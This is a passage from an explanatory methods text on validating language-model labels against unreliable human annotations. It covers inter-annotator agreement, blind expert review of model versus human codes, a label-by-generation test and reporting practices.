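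Shared surface cues seem less worrying here than in judgments of quality, because an expert can check a factual claim against the source text. The paraphrase data still give some reason for care, because the experts sided with the ensemble least often there. Those sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing, so word overlap is a poor guide.

Hiring cheap annotators doesn't fix bad labels. Nahum and colleagues also paid untrained crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. Even after the team rejected obviously careless answers, the workers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.07. An alternative annotator test against workers who agree this little would be nearly meaningless.

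### When people disagree with each other

Many disagreements between people are differences of judgment rather than mistakes. Two careful readers can differ over whether a speech uses moral language, and so can two models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that most disagreement between people and recent models is of this kind.

One study took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science papers and sampled 100 texts per task. Its three authors labelled all the texts without discussing them, and 13 models, seven of them open-weight, labelled the same texts from the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the authors agreed most, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61. Agreement between a model and the authors ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 on these tasks, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven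 tasks, the authors averaged 0.28 and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. The team held out one author's labels at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two authors agreed. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out author on about 89 percent of texts where the other two agreed and 66 percent where they didn't. Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts that divided the authors.

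These results strongly suggest that a mismatch with one person's label is only weak evidence of a model error. They suggest less strongly that the models are right. On the least reliable task, judging whether a speech was emotive, the three authors agreed on 53 percent of texts, about what guessing would produce, so a model can easily be "comparable" to people on that task.

Shared surface cues could also produce the pattern. Suppose three people label speeches as being about tax or not. Each person follows an obvious cue, such as the word "tax", on 80 percent of speeches, and on the rest makes an idiosyncratic judgment that has an even chance of matching the cue. Two people then agree on 82 percent of speeches. A program that only looks for the word agrees with each person on 90 percent, so it matches every person better than they match each other, without understanding the text. A very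 good annotator compared with noisy ones would produce the same figures, so the agreement rates can't separate the two explanations.

The instructions may also have helped the models. Nakamura and colleagues drafted most of each codebook (the written definitions and rules for a task) with GPT-5.5, then checked the drafts against the original papers. A codebook written by a model may be easier for models to follow. This is a smaller concern because the team got the same main findings when they repeated the analysis on three papers with their original codebooks.

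Better instructions reduced disagreement on one task, labelling whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After the team rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the authors rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models improved too, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse. A team that finds low agreement between its reference model and people should therefore try clarifying the question before replacing the model. For the bus-fare pair, specifying whether an unsupported premise counts against an argument if most readers would accept it anyway would help.

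Rules that are too mechanical, however, can raise agreement by replacing the original question with an easier one. The paper notes that counting a keyword is perfectly repeatable but usually a bad measure of the concept.

Some texts will stay ambiguous under any sensible instructions, so Nakamura's team proposes reporting a range. Suppose a researcher wants the share of 1,000 speeches that use moral language, and 260 clearly do while another 100 are ambiguous. The share is 26 percent if none of the ambiguous speeches count and 36 percent if they all do. A candidate's score can be reported the same way. If people find 60 of 300 pairs ambiguous and the candidate gets 180 of the other 240 right, its accuracy is between 60 and 80 percent.

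So that people don't have to check every text for ambiguity, the team first estimates the share of ambiguous texts from disagreement among models, then corrects it with a random human sample, using the same arithmetic as before. If the models' disagreement marks 10 percent of all texts and 11 percent of the sample as ambiguous, but people find 14 percent of the sample ambiguous, the corrected figure is 10 + (14 − 11) = 13 percent.

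### Asking an expert who doesn't know the source

Another way to handle unreliable human labels is to have a new expert judge them and the model's labels on equal terms. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, using messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant. Three trained people and five models labelled the messages with any of 72 codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". An education researcher who had taken no part in the labelling then judged 855 pairs of code sets. Each pair covered one message and was shown in random order, without the sources' names. The researcher could prefer either set, accept both or reject both.

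The models did badly on the usual measure of overlap, which is the number of codes two sets share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. But when the expert compared a person's codes with a model's and preferred one set, the expert chose the person's 51.5 percent of the time and the model's 48.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

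That near tie depends on which models took part. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59 percent of decided comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. With a weaker set of models, the human coders would have clearly won. For a team choosing a reference model, the differences between models matter more than the average.

The people agreed fairly well on the single code "ELA Skills Development" (English language arts), with an overlap of 0.48. When only one of two sets contained that code, the expert endorsed it 61 percent of the time if a model had assigned it and 30 percent if a person had. The three people may have learned to apply the code too narrowly during their joint training, an error that high agreement among them can hide.

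The expert endorsed 86 percent of the human uses of "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils at different levels, and 27 percent of the models' uses. Liu and colleagues found 15 codes where people did much better, and they attribute the gap to teaching goals that the messages imply but don't state. People and models agreed most on codes with clear wording in the message, such as "Grading", where agreement was 0.63.

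This is the most direct evidence here that people and models agree most where surface cues are enough to choose a label. Those labels can still be right, since a teacher who asks for help grading essays is asking about grading. But a high average agreement can come mostly from the easy labels, so a team should check the reference model separately on the labels that require inference.

The study's main weakness is that it relied on one expert. Another expert might have sided with the human coders on the disputed codes. The expert may also have preferred sets with more codes. The three best models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders, while GPT-4o left 41 percent of messages without any code and came last. Comparing only sets of equal size would be a simple way to test for this preference.

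The method would work well for a reference model. When Llama and the crowd disagree about an argument pair, a new expert could review the pair with both labels, shown in random order and without their sources. The check should also include some pairs on which Llama and the crowd agree, and the expert should be able to reject the shared label. Otherwise the check would miss errors that both make, the same blind spot as in the search for errors in the factual datasets.

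A team can also test whether the reference relies on a surface cue such as argument length. The team labels the longer argument in each pair as the stronger, then scores that rule against the human labels. If the rule agrees with people as often as the reference does, the reference may have learned little more than length. It also helps to score the reference on pairs whose arguments are about equally long, where the rule is of no use.

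### Checks that need no human labels

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, proposes a test for when a team has no human labels it trusts. The test checks a label by generating new text from it. Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. The model then writes 100 new passages on the same subject that are meant to be negative. Software converts every passage into a list of numbers and uses the lists to measure how similar the passages are. The label passes if the original is about as similar to the new passages as they are to each other.

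Two conditions have to hold before this result means anything:

- When the model labels its own new passages, at least 90 percent must get the label they were written for.
- Passages written for different labels must differ from each other.

Hansen applied the method to five financial texts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" passed for all five texts. With five levels, two labels failed, because the model gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5 to 7 percent of the passages it had written to be mostly negative. This test, which needed no human labels, suggests that the model didn't draw a stable line between "negative" and "mostly negative".

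On sentences from financial news where the human annotators all agreed, 82 percent of Claude's labels passed and 92 percent matched the human labels. Where the annotators disagreed, 68 percent passed and 65 percent matched. In every mismatch the annotators had answered neutral, but some of those sentences look like news that could move a share price.

The second condition is flawed, at least as Hansen describes the test. It measures the similarity between texts written for two different labels, then sets the pass mark by simulating that same similarity, so a model that ignored the labels would still pass about 95 percent of the time.

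For one Reddit comment about interest rates, the published average similarity between generated positive and negative comments was 0.611. The original comment needed a similarity of only 0.575 to pass as negative, so a typical positive comment would have passed as negative too. A better test would check that texts written for different labels are less similar to each other than texts written for the same label.

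Even a repaired version couldn't detect a misconception that affects both reading and writing. Hansen acknowledges that errors in the two directions could cancel out, but considers this highly unlikely because they would have to match. A single misconception could make them match, though. A model that mistakes length for logical strength will label the longer argument as stronger. When it writes a pair in which A is meant to be stronger, it will make A longer and then label the pair correctly. Hansen also notes that a language model reads and writes with the same network, which makes this kind of error more plausible.

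The method also fails when a model refuses to write the text. Hansen gives hate speech as an example, and such refusals would be an obstacle for a study of replies to hate speech.

An older and simpler check is whether several models agree with each other. In 2024, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues proposed using this agreement to predict whether a software engineering labelling task was suitable for language models. Later results give the check some support. In the study of teachers' messages, people had assigned the same code in 63 percent of cases where all five models assigned it, but in only 12 percent of cases where a single model did.

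Low agreement among capable models is a good reason to check the instructions. High agreement is a much weaker reason to trust the labels, because models can make the same mistake.

People can sometimes label many pages at once by judging whole websites. Essential AI had people identify 42 websites that were almost entirely about mathematics, which gave it 16,199 pages with a known subject. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that Qwen2.5-32B, whose labels trained the small labeller, classified 98.0 percent of those pages as mathematics, compared with only 0.5 percent of all the pages in a sample of about 100 million.

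The second figure is essential because a model can find every mathematics page by labelling too many pages as mathematics. A simple word-based classifier found 98.5 percent of the same pages, but only by labelling 48 percent of the whole sample as mathematics. The check takes little work for the number of pages it covers. It doesn't show how Qwen did on mathematics pages from other sites, which may look quite different, or how many of the other pages Qwen labelled as mathematics were really mathematics pages.

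### What to report

Readers need enough information to judge the human labels as well as the model's. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, report the agreement between annotators, and justify the choice of ε. They also recommend naming every model compared and giving its score, not only the best one. Nakamura and colleagues also recommend publishing the codebook and the agreement figures from a random part of the data.

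A few details are easy to leave out and can change the conclusion:

- how the team drew the human sample, and each item's chance of selection if the chances differed
- how many people labelled each item, and how the team handled three-way splits
- whether the annotators could see a model's label before choosing their own
- whether the team had already used the same items to choose the reference or its prompt
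- what stopped the annotators from using a language model

Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used language models for their tasks. If many online annotators do this, a comparison with "human" labels is partly another comparison between models. Nakamura's team turned off copying and pasting for its crowd workers and screened for bots, which makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

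It also helps to write "agreement with Llama 3.3 70B" wherever that is the measure, and to keep "accuracy" for comparisons with labels that someone has checked. For the invented candidate, a complete result could read:

The candidate matched Llama 3.3 70B on 80 percent of 20,000 pairs. Three graduate students labelled a random 300 of these pairs without seeing any model's labels. On average, any two students agreed on 74 percent of the pairs. Llama matched the three students' majority label on 75 percent, and the candidate matched it on 68 percent. After correction, the candidate's estimated agreement with the students on all 20,000 pairs is 67 percent (95 percent interval: 63 to 71).
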